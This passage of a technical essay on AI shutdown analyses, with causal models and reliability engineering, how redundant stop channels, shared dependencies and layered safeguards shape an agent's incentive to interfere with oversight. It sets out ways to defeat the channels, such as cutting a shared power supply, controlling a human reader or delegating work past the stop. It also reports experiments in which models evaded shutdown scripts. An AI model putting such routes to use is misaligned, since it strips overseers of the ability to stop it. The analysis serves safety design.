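Risk achievement worth, another of the engineers' measures, would not show the rising gains. It is the probability of system failure when a component has failed, divided by the probability in normal conditions. For the first channel the agent disables, it is 0.01/0.001 = 10. For the second it is 0.1/0.01 = 10, and for the third it is 1/0.1 = 10, although disabling the third gains the agent a hundred times as much as disabling the first. To compare a gain with a cost, an analyst needs the difference between the two probabilities, not their ratio.

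Birnbaum importance also indicates which channel is the best target when reliabilities differ. Suppose C1 has reliability 0.99, C2 has reliability 0.9, and the agent can disable only one. The importance of C1 is 0.1 and that of C2 is 0.01. Disabling C1 gains 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, while disabling C2 gains 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. If the costs are equal, the agent should disable the more reliable channel, because the weaker one that remains is less likely to stop it.

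By contrast, when a stop needs every channel, the channels form a series structure, in which the least reliable component has the highest importance. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) illustrates this with three components. But the agent's gain is the same whichever channel it disables, regardless of importance, because disabling any one is certain to prevent the stop.

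In all these structures, a component's importance depends on the reliabilities of the other components, not its own. An analyst therefore needs failure data for C2 to estimate the incentive to disable C1 in the two-channel example. Rausand suggests starting with rough estimates, calculating the importance of each component, and collecting better data only for the components that matter most. The formulas here do not apply to channels that fail together.

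### What the agent believes about the backup

So far the agent has known the true value of q. If its estimate is wrong, it still acts on that estimate, but its expected utility depends on the true value. If disabling C1 has a cost of 0.1, an agent that cannot observe C2 disables C1 when it thinks the backup fails more than one time in ten.

| True q | Agent's estimate of q | Agent's choice | True expected utility of that choice | ICI on C1 in the true model |
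|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | Disable | −0.1 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | Disable | −0.05 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | Leave | 0 | Yes |

In the first row, the backup never fails and C1 has no ICI, but the agent disables C1 anyway because it expects to gain 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. In the third row, the agent passes up a real gain of 0.1. Improving a backup without changing the agent's estimate of its reliability would therefore make the stop more reliable but leave the agent just as likely to interfere.

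In Carey's thesis, an ICI is a property of a model of the real situation, whereas intent is a property of a model of the agent's beliefs. An analyst can also apply the ICI inequality to the model of the agent's beliefs by replacing q with the agent's estimate of it, and the inequality then holds in the first row. The model of the real situation is the right one for working out what a well-informed agent could gain, and the model of the agent's beliefs for predicting what this particular agent will do.

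An agent's belief about q also affects whether it thinks the backup is worth inspecting. If the true q is 0.95, observing C2 is worth 0.045. An agent certain that the backup works would value the observation at zero, while one that puts q at 0.9 would value it at 0.09, twice its true value.

The agent may be unsure of q without being wrong. With one backup, only its average estimate matters to the choice between disabling C1 and leaving it alone. An agent that thinks q is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1 acts like one that is sure it is 0.95. With several channels, the average is not enough. Suppose the agent believes that all three channels come from the same manufacturer and that each fails either never or 20% of the time, with equal probability. The average failure rate is still 10%, but the chance that all three fail is

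0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004,

four times the figure for an agent that is sure of the 10%. The expected gain from disabling one channel rises from 0.009 to 0.016.

An agent that learns from experience may need many trials to estimate the backup's failure rate accurately. Suppose the backup's true q is 0.95, and the agent watches 20 independent tests and uses the observed failure rate as its estimate. With probability 0.36, the backup passes every test, and the agent concludes that it never fails and is not worth checking. With probability about 0.08, the backup fails at least three times. The agent then estimates a failure rate of at least 15% and disables C1 at a cost of 0.1, even though an agent that knew the true rate would leave C1 alone.

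## Does redundancy remove an agent's reason to interfere with oversight?

Engineers give a system several shutdown channels so that it still shuts down if one fails. If the system is an agent trying to avoid shutdown, the extra channels can also make interference not worth attempting. But they don't change how much staying on is worth to the agent, so it could still benefit from bypassing all of them at once.

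In the examples below, each channel again works for certain unless someone disables it, and any one channel is enough to stop the agent. Staying on is worth 10 to the agent, and it loses 1 for each channel it disables. The examples are again invented, and the numbers are calculated directly from them.

### How extra channels deter interference

An agent facing n channels gains a net utility of 10 − n if it disables them all, and only loses utility if it disables only some. It therefore disables all the channels if there are nine, is indifferent if there are ten, and disables none if there are eleven. Fewer channels are enough to deter it if disabling each one reduces its utility by more, as three were when the reduction was 4 each.

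A partial attempt can also give the agent away. Suppose it disables the channels one at a time, and operators notice each attempt with probability 0.2. If they notice, they stop the agent at once, and it has already paid for the attempts it made. The agent gets past all n channels with probability 0.8ⁿ and makes 5(1 − 0.8ⁿ) attempts on average, so its expected utility is

10 × 0.8ⁿ − 5(1 − 0.8ⁿ).

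| Channels | Chance that nobody notices | Utility without monitoring | Utility with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 9 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 8 | 4.60 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 7 | 2.68 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 6 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 5 | −0.08 |

With monitoring, five channels are enough to deter the agent. But if it somehow got past one, it would attack the other four, because four channels are few enough to be worth attacking.

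Redundancy deters the agent by making it act five separate times. If a single action disabled all five channels, the operators would have only one chance to notice it, and the agent would lose 1 unit of utility only once. Its expected utility would be 10 × 0.8 − 1 = 7, the same as with one channel.

### Shared dependencies and ways around the channels

Without monitoring, the agent can get at most 10 − n against n channels, or 0 if there are ten or more. Control of the stop itself, S, would give it 10, so the value of control of S is n, up to a maximum of 10. Each extra channel up to the tenth reduces by 1 what the agent can get by disabling channels and increases by 1 what it would gain from preventing the stop in some other way.

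Whether the agent can obtain that gain depends on which variables its decision can affect. Suppose one power supply, P, feeds three channels, and a channel works only if it has power and the agent has not disabled it. For an agent that cannot disable any channel itself, controlling P alone is worth 10, as much as controlling all three channels. Controlling P would still be worth 10 if it fed seven more channels.

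Now suppose the agent can switch off the shared power supply or the individual channels, at a cost of 4 for each thing it switches off. Disabling three channels would give it a utility of −2, while cutting the power gives it 6, so it cuts the power. The supply and each channel then have an instrumental control incentive (ICI). If C1 alone behaved as it would have with the power on, it would stop the agent, and utility would fall from 6 to −4. With separate supplies and the same cost, no single channel had an ICI.

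Engineers can remove this weakness by designing each channel to stop the agent when the channel loses power. Cutting the supply would then stop the agent, and control of P would be worth 0. A shared network is harder to protect in this way, because someone who controlled it could send false signals as well as cut it off.

A person can also be a shared dependency. Suppose three monitors send their reports to one reader, who decides whether to stop the agent. Controlling the reader's response is worth 10 to the agent, however many monitors there are. It would still be worth 10 if the agent needed the reader's approval to continue, because an agent with that control could get the approval.

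The agent may not need to interfere with the shutdown system. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent may already have delegated work to another agent, scheduled a later action or launched a program that runs independently. If the agent in the example gains 10 from finishing its work, rather than from staying on, a delegated program could finish the work and produce the 10 even if every channel worked. Ten channels that all end the same process would not prevent this, because the path from the decision to utility bypasses S.

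*Safe AI Evaluation* proposes a coordinated shutdown that tracks these dependencies and also ends the related work, followed by a check from an independent verifier. The agents must be unable to modify the records used in this process, because otherwise the records would themselves be a shared dependency.

### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers have long dealt with an accidental version of this problem, which they call common-cause failure. Several components fail together because of one shared cause, so redundancy protects less well than expected from their separate failure rates. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which exposes several components to the root cause. For example, two pressure sensors might both fail because solids plug a tap they share. Other coupling factors include shared software,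 maintenance staff or location.

The most common way to estimate the effect is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures have a shared cause and that a shared cause always takes out every channel. If each channel fails with probability 0.1 and β is also 0.1, the shared part is 0.01 and the separate part is 0.09. Three channels then all fail with probability of about

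0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107,

compared with 0.001 if they failed independently.

| Channels | Chance that all fail, independent | Chance that all fail, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0100 |

Adding channels cannot bring the last column below 0.01. Halving β would lower the figure for three channels to about 0.006. Engineers reduce β by separating the channels physically and electrically, and by using different hardware and software in each.

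Estimates of β are rough. A 37-question checklist in IEC 61508, a functional safety standard, gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the devices that carry out a shutdown. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the checklist's scores seem arbitrary and are unexplained.

A bigger limitation is that β describes only how often a shared cause occurs by accident. An agent that can bring about the shared cause on purpose makes it certain. With three channels and β at 0.1, doing so would raise the agent's expected utility from about 0.11 to 10. With β at 0.001, the agent would gain slightly more, because its expected utility would start at about 0.01. A low β is therefore no evidence that the shared node is safe from the agent. *The Law of Stop* (2026) identifies this as the difference between AI and ordinary engineered systems, since an AI system may be able to model its own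 stop mechanism and act to defeat it.

### Do layered AI safeguards fail together?

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests several independent and overlapping layers of defence for general-purpose AI, but says they are unlikely to be sufficient on their own. How much the layers help depends heavily on how independent they are. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and once in ten cases if they are perfectly correlated.

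Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI systems against seven general conditions in which a technique might fail. Learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor all fit easily into current training methods, and they share five of those conditions, including the early emergence of deception during training. Only one condition, dangerous generalization from training, clearly undermines both debate between AI systems and direct intervention on a model's internal representations. The comparison is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory.

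Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of fixed rules and four language models acting as judges, all of which check an AI agent's actions before they take effect. The test included 1,119 actions, 560 of which the safeguards should block.

| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Predicted joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
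| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Fitting the beta-factor model to the two judges gives a β of about 0.46, well above the range in the IEC checklist. Adding a third judge from the same vendor reduced the joint misses only from 29 actions to 26. Yang could not determine how much of the joint failure was due to actions that are hard for any judge and how much was due to similarities in how the judges work.

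The rules did better as a partner because they match patterns in text and use no language model, but Yang could not establish that the rules and the judges fail independently. On a separate set of actions that the rules had not been designed to cover, mostly in cloud computing and infrastructure, the rules alone missed 52.9%. An additional pack of rules reduced their overall misses by a fifth (counting escalations to a human as misses) but caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through. Testing the rules alone would therefore have overestimated what the pack added to the judges.

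*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) likewise found that seven layered chatbot safeguards were not independent, though its experiment could not show that the particular mechanisms the layers combined were the reason.

Neither experiment is about shutdown channels, and the actions in Yang's experiment did not come from an adversary that adapted to the safeguards. Yang warns against relying on the near-independent result against an adaptive adversary. An agent trying to avoid oversight would have reason to look for actions that every layer misses.

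### Adding channels or removing the path

Adding a channel changes the numbers in the model but leaves a path from the decision through each channel to utility. The path test still flags the old channels, and it also flags the new one if the agent's decision can reach it. The deterrence depends on the numbers, which can change. Suppose there are three channels, and disabling each one lowers the agent's utility by 4. The agent is deterred while staying on adds less than 12. If staying on added 15 in its next task, the agent would disable all three and gain 3 overall.

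Designers could instead change the agent's objective so that its utility does not depend on whether a stop occurs. This removes every path from S to utility. If the graph is correct and the channels affect utility only through S, none of them can then have an ICI or positive value of control, no matter how hard they are to disable, how often they fail or what they share.

*Agent Incentives* illustrates such a redesign with the content recommender. The system earns reward for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, rather than actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions no longer raises the reward, but the system still has an ICI on predicted clicks, so it tries to choose posts that the user would like. The model has to predict the original user's clicks. If its predictions already include the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions, the redesign may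 not prevent manipulation in practice. Everitt and colleagues list several other methods that remove ICIs, including path-specific objectives, which exclude effects along a chosen path from what the agent maximizes.

Changing the agent's utilities can remove its reason to interfere with shutdown without changing the graph, though the two kinds of change are easy to confuse. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 from staying on, and the designers give it 10 whenever it is off. It then has no reason to interfere, but its utility still depends on S in two ways that happen to cancel. If staying on is really worth 11, the agent gains by preventing the stop, and if it is worth 9, the agent gains by causing one.

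A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley has a similar conclusion in a more general setting. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that, under Thornley's assumptions, an agent tries to prevent a shutdown if it prefers what would happen without one, and tries to cause one if it prefers what would happen with a shutdown.

Removing the path completely makes the agent less useful. Being stopped usually matters to an agent because it prevents later work, so an objective that gives no weight to the stop must also give no weight to that later work. MONA has this limitation and uses an overseer's approval to reward actions that will be useful later. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax" in reduced performance, and that a better understanding of shutdown resistance would help people decide whether that loss is justified.

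Redundancy requires extra equipment and maintenance, and it also makes false stops more likely, because each added channel can stop the agent by mistake. If each channel has an independent 1% chance of doing so on a given day, three channels cause a false stop on about 3% of days and ten on about 10%.

Removing the path also leaves the agent with no reason to keep the channels working. If disabling C1 freed some memory and so saved the agent 0.1, an agent indifferent to the stop would disable it. Thorstad notes that Nate Soares and colleagues, in an influential 2015 account of the shutdown problem, also asked for agents that tend to repair broken safety measures. With C1 disabled, C2 and C3 would still work, so designers have a reason to keep several channels even after changing the objective.

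### What training would reward

Value of control measures how much an agent could gain by controlling a variable, but an agent that learns by trial and error must also discover that gain. Redundancy should make that discovery much less likely. This is an inference from the example's reward structure, without experimental evidence.

Suppose that early in training the agent disables each channel at random in one episode out of a hundred, independently. With one channel, it earns the reward for staying on in 1% of episodes. With three, it does so in one episode out of a million. Disabling C1 pays only when the agent happens to disable C2 and C3 as well, so on average it brings in

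10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001,

against a cost of 1. Training would therefore discourage attempts on each channel long before the agent was likely to hit on all three together.

A shared dependency would remove this protection, because the agent would need only one lucky action to discover the reward. Training with some channels out of service could also weaken it. In an episode where only C3 works, disabling C3 earns the full 10, so the agent could learn that step first and then learn to disable the other channels too. The one-step optimiser in the previous section similarly disabled the remaining channels once one was out for repair.

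A planning agent that understands how its shutdown system works can predict the result of disabling every channel, so it doesn't have to discover that result by chance. The lack of a training signal therefore protects better against systems that learn only from reward than against systems that can reason about their own oversight.

### Evidence from shutdown tests

A search found no published shutdown tests with more than one stop mechanism. The two tests described here each used a single request or script. They show how often models fail to comply with a stop, but not how additional stop mechanisms would change the models' behavior.

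In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a stop request into records of software tasks and developer conversations. They ran 63,000 trials on seven models, which could check whether the request came from the operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in the developer conversations. The highest rate for any model on a single set was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still carried on, often to finish the task.

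An earlier experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad reviews, did let models interfere with the mechanism. Thirteen models worked on a list of math problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three of them avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Explicitly telling them to allow it reduced the rate to 2% or less in two of these models but only to 72% in the third. In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behavior in three leading models by also telling them how to carry out the shutdown. Thorstad cautions against drawing broad conclusions from one study of a single, harmless task.

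Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a stop would score as fully compliant in their test. They suggest that future tests put the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, where the agent could tamper with it. A version with several shutdown channels could then record how often models disable one, some or all of them, and whether they tamper with a shared component instead.

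## Does an action with no effect still count as a cause, or as intended?

Incentives concern what an agent could gain by acting differently. After a shutdown, an investigator may instead want to know which channel caused it, or what the agent was trying to do. In the two-channel example, the agent can disable C1 but not C2, and either channel is enough to stop it. If the agent leaves C1 alone and both channels work, C2 would have stopped it even with C1 disabled. Theories of causation differ on whether C1 still counts as a cause of the stop.

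### The but-for test and INUS conditions

Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) starts from the but-for test, which courts commonly use. Under this test, C1 caused the stop only if the stop would not have occurred without C1. If C1 had failed, C2 would still have stopped the agent, so C1 was not a cause. The same reasoning rules out C2, so neither channel caused the stop, even though nothing else could have produced it.

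The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a looser relation in *Causes and Conditions* (1965). In his example, a short circuit starts a house fire. The short circuit was not sufficient, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler, and it was not necessary, because an overturned stove could have started a fire too. Mackie called it an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. If each shutdown channel needed its own battery, C1 would be an INUS condition of the stop, because it could stop the agent only with its battery, and C2 could also stop the agent with its own. In the basic example, C1 is sufficient alone, and Mackie calls such a factor "at least" an INUS condition.

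That is not enough to make C1 the cause on a particular occasion. According to Mackie, saying that one thing caused another often also implies that every sufficient condition present included the first. If C2 is working, there is a sufficient condition that does not include C1, so C1 again does not count as the cause. If a single button press had set off both channels, the press would count, because it would be part of both sufficient conditions.

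The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) states Mackie's theory without that requirement, and reports general agreement that the theory handles overdetermination. C1 and C2 are both causes in this version. They are also both causes under the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed for use in court. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were actually present and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without it.

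### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define causes in structural causal models by applying the but-for test while holding some other variables fixed. With C2 held dead, the stop occurs if C1 works but not if C1 is dead, so C1 counts as a cause. The same comparison revealed that the stop depends on C1, which the total effect does not show when the backup works.

Every version of the definition requires that the proposed cause and the outcome both actually occurred, and that the cause has no unnecessary parts. The versions differ in the values at which an analyst may hold the other variables. The 2001 original and the 2005 update allow values that the variables did not actually have. As a safeguard, they require that the stop still occur in the altered situation as long as C1 works. C1 and C2 then each count as a cause on their own.

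Halpern's 2015 modification lets the analyst hold variables fixed only at their actual values. C2 was working, so the analyst cannot hold it fixed as failed. Switching off C1 alone does not prevent the stop, but switching off both channels does. The joint cause is therefore "C1 worked and C2 worked", and C1 is only part of it.

| Test, with both channels working | Either channel is enough | Both channels are needed |
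|---|---|---|
| But-for test | C1 is not a cause | C1 is a cause |
| Mackie's conditions of 1965 | C1 is not a cause | C1 is a cause |
| Original and updated Halpern–Pearl | C1 is a cause | C1 is a cause |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | C1 is part of a joint cause | C1 is a cause |

Halpern discusses the same contrast using a forest fire that follows both a lightning strike and a dropped match. He thinks it is reasonable to prefer either a definition under which each event counts as a cause outright or one that distinguishes the two columns, as the modified version does.

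The verdict can change when the model includes more detail. Suppose C1 acts faster, so that C2 finds the agent already stopped. Let K1 and K2 record which channel actually cut the power:

K1 = C1;
K2 = 1 if C2 = 1 and K1 = 0, and 0 otherwise;
S = 1 if K1 = 1 or K2 = 1, and 0 otherwise.

K2 was actually 0, so even the modified definition lets the analyst hold it at 0. Switching C1 off then prevents the stop. C1 is therefore a cause by itself under every version of the definition and C2 is not a cause, a pattern called preemption.

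Merely recording how an outcome came about can have a similar effect. Halpern adds variables to the forest fire example for "lightning only", "match only" and "both". The modified definition then counts the lightning and the match as full causes, because the analyst can hold the first two variables at 0. He defends this result by arguing that someone who includes such variables cares about the mechanism.

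### A cause that is not worth controlling

The extra variables do not change what the agent could gain. In the preemption example, C1 alone caused the stop and C2 did nothing, but control of C1 is still worth 0 and control of C2 is worth 1. An analyst who inferred incentives from an incident report would wrongly pick C1.

Grading the causes does not solve the problem. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

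1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote was decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 win each winning vote is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

With three working channels, any one of which is enough, the stop depends on C1 only if the other two have failed. So k = 2, and C1 has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. Chockler and Halpern suggest this use themselves, taking a degree of 1/3 as a sign that a system can survive any two simultaneous failures. More generally, if there are n working channels and a stop needs m of them, each has a degree of 1/(n − m + 1). The denominator is the number of channels the agent must disable to stay on.

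The next table gives the degrees for three channels when staying on is worth 10 and disabling costs nothing.

| Working channels needed for a stop | Degree of responsibility of C1 | Gain from disabling C1 alone | Gain from disabling all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The degree describes how people divide responsibility, and Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that it matches their judgments qualitatively. A degree of 1/3 does not mean that disabling C1 achieves a third of what the agent wants, and the degree would be the same if staying on were worth 10,000.

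*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects that the degree depends only on the smallest group of changes that includes a given cause. For example, if a stop occurs when C3 works or when C1 and C2 both work, the agent must disable C3 and one of the others to prevent it. All three channels have a degree of 1/2, even though every successful pair includes C3. The paper instead uses the Shapley value, which would give C3 a share of 20/3 out of 10 and the others 5/3 each. This ranks the channels better, but disabling C3 alone still gains the agent nothing.

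Uncertainty about the backup separates responsibility from gain even more clearly. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before it acted. If C2 works with probability q, leaving C1 alone has a degree of responsibility for the stop of 1/2 when C2 works and 1 when it does not. The degree of blame is therefore

q × 1/2 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q/2.

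At q = 0.95 this is 0.525, more than ten times the 0.05 that the agent could gain by disabling C1.

A later measure, from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), comes much closer. It bases blameworthiness on how much more likely an action makes the outcome than an alternative would. For leaving C1 alone, this difference is 1 − q, which equals the total effect. The paper uses a story by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt to illustrate a backup that is certain to work. Jones poisons Smith, while Black stands ready to make Jones shoot Smith if Jones doesn't poison him. The poisoning is a cause of the death, but if Black was certain to succeed, Jones's blameworthiness is 0.

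Blameworthiness still differs from the agent's net gain when actions have costs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner multiply the difference in probability by a discount when the alternative costs more, whereas the agent subtracts the cost. Leaving C1 alone can therefore have positive blameworthiness for the stop even when disabling C1 would leave the agent worse off.

### When does an agent intend an outcome?

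Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues say in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would become just as good once the same outcome was guaranteed under it. For example, someone who waters plants to make them grow would have no reason to water them if they were going to grow anyway.

If the agent disables C1 while the backup is dead, it gets a utility of 1, compared with 0 if it chooses "leave". Guaranteeing that the agent stays on would raise the utility of "leave" to 1, so the agent intends to stay on. Guaranteeing that C1 is off would do the same, so the agent also intends to switch C1 off, as a means of staying on. Guaranteeing that the unwatched warning light comes on would keep the utility of "leave" at 0, so the light is only a side effect.

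In symbols, let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative, and Y(π) the values that a set of variables Y takes under π. The central condition is

E[ U[Y(π)] | π′ ] ≥ E[ U | π ].

An instrumental control incentive (ICI) is defined by the opposite substitution, which keeps the agent's action and gives a variable the value it would have under another action. An unwelcome effect can therefore have an ICI without being intended. For example, the fine of 0.2 for disabling C1 has an ICI, but the agent does not intend it, because guaranteeing the fine under "leave" would only make leaving worse.

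### Several reasons at once

An agent may have several reasons for an action, and removing one may not change its choice. Suppose the backup is dead, and disabling C1 lowers the agent's utility by 0.2 but keeps the agent on (worth 1) and frees some memory (worth 0.5). Disabling C1 then gives 1.3, and leaving it alone gives 0. The agent would still disable C1 for the memory if doing so no longer kept it on, and would still disable C1 to stay on if doing so no longer freed memory. Neither outcome would count as intended under a simple test that removes one reason at a time, much as neither of two working channels counts as the cause of a stop under the but-for test.

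Ward and colleagues deal with this by looking for a minimal set of outcomes, meaning that guaranteeing all of them would make the alternative at least as good, but guaranteeing only some of them would not. Guaranteeing only that the agent stays on raises "leave" to 1, and guaranteeing only the memory raises it to 0.5. Guaranteeing both raises it to 1.5, above the 1.3 from disabling, so the agent intends both. The warning light is not in the set because adding it would contribute nothing.

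A refinement applies the same idea to chance. The outcome need only be guaranteed in certain circumstances, and that set of circumstances must also be minimal. If C2 fails 5% of the time and disabling C1 carries no penalty, an agent that disables C1 intends to stay on in the cases where C2 fails.

In another case, any working channel would stop the agent, so it disables all three at a penalty of 3 each, for a net gain of 1. The alternative is to disable none. If one or two channels were guaranteed to be off, the alternative would still yield 0, because a remaining channel would stop the agent. If all three were guaranteed to be off, it would yield 10. The three channels therefore form a minimal set, and the agent intends to disable each one, even though disabling any of them alone would achieve nothing. It also intends to stay on, which is a minimal set by itself.

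When the penalty for disabling each channel is 4, the agent leaves them all alone. The full set still has an ICI, but the agent leaves the channels alone to avoid the penalty and does not intend to keep them working. Guaranteeing that they work would lower the utility of "disable all" from −2 to −12.

The answer can depend on which alternatives the analyst considers. If a stop needs all three channels and disabling each one lowers the agent's utility by 4, an agent might disable only C2, for a net gain of 6. No single channel has an ICI. If the analyst compares the agent's choice only with disabling nothing, the agent intends to disable C2. If the alternatives include disabling C1, that action is just as good without any guarantee, so the minimal set is empty and the agent intends nothing. Ward and colleagues, like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner before them, therefore make the set of alternatives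 an explicit part of the definition. For an engineer investigating interference, disabling nothing is the more informative alternative to compare against.

### Intended outcomes and actual causes

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. The proof uses only the but-for test. If the outcome in some circumstance would have been the same under the alternative policy, guaranteeing it there would add nothing, so that circumstance could not belong to a minimal set. It follows that an agent does not intend an outcome in circumstances where every policy would produce it.

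The example with two power supplies shows that an action can cause an outcome without the agent intending that outcome by it. P2 always works, and the agent also connects P1. Under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, connecting P1 is a cause of the agent's staying on, and under the modified one it is part of a joint cause. But the agent knows it would have stayed on anyway, so it does not intend to stay on by connecting P1.

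Beliefs matter because the theorem concerns the agent's own model. The next table compares three agents that all disable C1 at no cost.

| What the agent believes about C2 | Actual state of C2 | Expected utility, disabling versus leaving | Outcomes the agent intends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | Dead | 1 versus 0 | C1 off, staying on | Stays on |
| Dead | Working | 1 versus 0 | C1 off, staying on | Stops |
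| Working | Working | 0 versus 0 | None | Stops |

The expected utilities are those in the agent's own model. The middle-row agent's action has no effect, but the agent has the same intentions as the successful agent above it, because intent does not depend on success. The agent in the last row performs the same action with the same result but intends nothing by it, not even that C1 should be off, because it is indifferent between its options.

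In the last two rows, disabling C1 did not cause the stop, because leaving C1 alone could never have prevented it. But disabling C1 did change what caused the stop. With C1 off, C2 is the only cause and has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the agent had left C1 alone, each channel would have had a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

Ward and colleagues also prove that the path test for an ICI applies to intention. If no directed path runs from the decision through a variable X to utility, guaranteeing X doesn't affect utility, so a minimal set excludes it. If there is such a path, they build a model in which the agent intends to influence X, much like the model in the completeness proof for the ICI. The test therefore cannot distinguish the agents in the table. Since the graph represents the agent's beliefs, an agent that wrongly thought it could reach C2 would have an extra arrow in its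 graph and could intend to disable C2.

### Inferring intention from behavior

An observer usually cannot inspect an agent's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues give a behavioral definition, in which the observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. They prove that this definition agrees with the original if the agent acts optimally under every such guarantee and departs from the alternative only when doing so is strictly better.

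Ward and colleagues tried the idea on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 urged them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

The inference can go wrong, as in another case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the added sentence alerted GPT-4 to what the instructions were for. A shutdown experiment could have the same problem if guaranteeing that the agent stayed on also gave it information about the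 backup.

### The earlier definition and its fault

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already used guaranteed outcomes and minimal sets to define which variables an agent intends to affect. They added that the value the agent intends such a variable to take must be the best one possible under its action. Ward and colleagues object that the best value may be one the agent cannot influence.

For example, suppose that one time in ten the operators forget to trigger the stop, and the agent stays on for a week whatever it does. Otherwise C1 stops it at once, unless the agent has disabled C1, in which case it stays on for a day. A week is worth 2, a day 1 and an immediate stop 0. Disabling C1 gives

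0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1,

compared with 0.2 for leaving it alone. The agent intends to affect how long it stays on. Since a week is the best possible value, the earlier definition implies that it intends to stay on for a week and does not intend to stay on for a day. But the extra day is its only reason for disabling C1. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the day as the intended outcome, in the nine cases out of ten where the agent's action makes the difference. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed some strain in their own definition when actions are chancy, and remarked that someone who buys a lottery ticket "hopes" to win the jackpot, rather than intending to.

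They also found a problem with minimal sets that carries over to Ward and colleagues' definition. In the example with freed memory, suppose the model has no separate variable for the memory and assigns the 0.5 directly to C1 being off. Guaranteeing that C1 is off now provides both benefits, while guaranteeing only that the agent stays on still provides 1, less than the 1.3 from disabling. The only minimal set that includes a channel or the stop is C1 alone, so the agent no longer counts as intending to stay on, even though staying on is its larger reason for acting. In a similar case, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add the missing variable. Adding a separate variable for the memory here makes staying on an intended outcome again.

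## How can an analyst check whether a flagged incentive has any value?

An analyst can apply the path test with only a graph, but needs every function and probability for an exact calculation. Analysts often have more than the graph but less than the full model. For example, they may know that any one channel can stop the agent, but not how often each channel fails. The six steps below start with the information that is easiest to get. They combine the definitions of incentives with a technique from reliability engineering, and do not come from a published method.

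1. Draw the graph and list the variables that pass the path test.
2. Wherever several arrows meet at a node, write down the rule that combines the causes.
3. Switch the agent's action, let everything downstream respond, and compute the total effect.
4. Find the smallest sets of variables that can change the outcome together, and compute the joint value of control of each set.
5. Repeat the calculations with a less reliable backup.
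6. Look for a single action or node that affects every member of one of those sets.

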